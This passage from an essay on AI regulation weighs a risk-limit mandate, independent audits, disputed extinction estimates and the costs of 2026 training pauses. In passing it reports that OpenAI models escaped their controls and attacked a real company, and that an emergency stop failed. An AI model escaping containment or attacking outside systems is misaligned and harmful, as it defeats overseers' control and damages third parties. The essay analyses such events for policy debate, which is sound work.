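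The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited becomes weaker as models improve. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 1 in 100 chance that a model is badly misaligned, a 1 in 3 chance that the safeguards then fail and a 1 in 400 chance that the model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe. If these are independent, the risk is 1 in 120,000, which just meets the example mandate's limit of 1 in 100,000. If a successor had a 1 in 40 chance of being capable enough, the risk would be 1 in 12,000, more than eight times the limit, even if the developer were just as careful. The developer would therefore need better safeguards or better evidence of alignment for each new model.

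Giving assessors more access helps, but it doesn't always settle the question. METR saw extensive non-public data for two further documents in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had seen this evidence, as a regulator could insist on doing, and still thought that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

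The investigation of the Hugging Face attack had more practical limits. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say they spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They also knew their work might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, which influenced some of their editing and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Assessors with a legal right of entry would not have this concern, because they would not need an invitation.

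Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out four levels of assurance that audits of AI companies might provide. At the lowest level, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information and examine more of the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. They also warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

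Dean Ball, who opposed Tegmark's approval system, is one of the paper's dozens of contributors, who did not have to endorse all of it. Someone can want much better audits without wanting to ban every model the auditors cannot clear.

Developers admit that they cannot yet rigorously prove safety. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI says that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, or training by reward. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. But OpenAI calls full safety cases "aspirational" and expects that making them as rigorous for AI will be difficult.

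A mandate with a limit of 1 in 100,000 would therefore amount to a ban at present, unless the regulator accepted a good deal of expert judgement in place of measurement. A developer could still prove that its test environments have no internet connection, that alerts reach someone who will stop the test and that the emergency stop works. Companies got each of these wrong in 2026, and a regulator could check all three. Passing these checks would be good evidence that a company was careful, but it would not establish the probability of a catastrophe.

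### Where the 10% figure comes from

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Daniel Castro replied in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* that no such number has an empirical basis. He argued that nobody can calculate how often AI systems try to exterminate humanity, because none ever has, and that no tested model converts today's abilities into a probability of extinction.

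Castro adds that extinction would require a long chain of events. An AI system would have to become vastly more capable, acquire aims that conflict with human interests and gain enough autonomy and resources. People would then have to fail to detect or contain it, and it would have to overcome every remaining obstacle. He compares the warnings with earlier fears that did not come true. One was that "grey goo", a swarm of self-copying nanomachines, would consume the world, and another was that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole that would swallow it.

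Castro is right that Hubinger's 10% figure is a personal judgement. But that is not evidence that the true figure is low, since a critic who proposed 1 in 10,000 would have no historical record to calculate it from either. If nobody can put a number on the risk, it is a case of Knightian uncertainty, and Castro needs some other reason to treat the risk as small.

The chain of five steps is very improbable only if the individual steps are unlikely. If each step has a 20% chance, given the steps before it, the chance of all five is about 1 in 3,000. If each has a 60% chance, it is about 8%. Castro writes that researchers have demonstrated pieces of the chain in controlled settings. By the time he wrote, OpenAI's models had also escaped their controls and attacked a real company. That incident makes a failure to contain a model more plausible, but it is much weaker evidence for the other steps.

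Castro's historical comparisons have a similar weakness. Physicists had good reason to dismiss the fear that a particle collider would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, because cosmic rays have struck the planet with even greater energy for billions of years without doing so. Advanced AI has no comparable natural record. Nobody has built the machines that were supposed to cause grey goo, so its absence is little evidence of whether they would be dangerous. Castro also leaves out asbestos and leaded petrol, where the early warnings were right.

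The exact figure may matter less than the dispute suggests. Hubinger's 10% chance over a decade is about 1% a year, ten times the earlier break-even point for a mandate that halves the risk. That estimate could be ten times too high and the mandate would still break even. But if much of the danger comes from models that developers never release, a release rule may remove far less than half of the risk. If it removed only 5%, the break-even point would rise to 1% a year, and even Hubinger's estimate would barely justify the cost.

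Castro supports testing, containment and monitoring, and argues that more capable AI could help researchers with all three. Like him, MacCarthy and Beier consider the attention to extinction a distraction, but they want new regulation because of the harm that has already happened.

### What the 2026 pauses cost

OpenAI slowed its own work more than once in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early signs that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the company's critical threshold for cyber abilities. After the September escape, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It also abandoned the training run of the model involved and planned to start a new one.

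Delay is worthwhile only if people learn or fix something in the meantime. OpenAI's emergency stop failed in September, and by November the company had a system that could act within 35 seconds. That is an improvement, although the engineers might have achieved it without a pause.

TechSpot reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for slower development so that safeguards can catch up. But according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), the company was developing its systems twice as fast in November as the year before.

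A pause in training can also delay progress by less than the length of the pause, because researchers may continue with smaller experiments. Suppose a company put off training its next model for two months, but the model's new abilities arrived only a week later than planned. The company would have gained two months for safety work, but it would have delayed any danger from those abilities by only a week.

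We can learn little from OpenAI's pauses about how much damage an open-ended mandate would do. The company chose when to stop and which work to continue, so it presumably chose pauses it could withstand. A developer for whom stopping would have been ruinous had no reason to volunteer, so the pauses we can observe are probably less damaging than average. Other developers also kept working, so not all new models were delayed at once. A rule that stopped every developer would delay more of the benefits and probably more of the danger.

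OpenAI also decided itself when its repairs were good enough. Under the example mandate, a regulator would decide, using a standard that nobody can currently meet. Staff and investors will wait 11 days for a company to fix a fault, but many would leave if nobody could tell them when work would resume. Each additional month might therefore do the company much more harm than the first.

Opponents of a mandate cannot rely on the pauses either, because a company that stops briefly may not stop when doing so would be expensive. Mowshowitz's article lists criticisms of Anthropic, including that its revised safety policy dropped a commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. MacCarthy and Beier doubt that any company can hold back for long while it fears a rival will race ahead.
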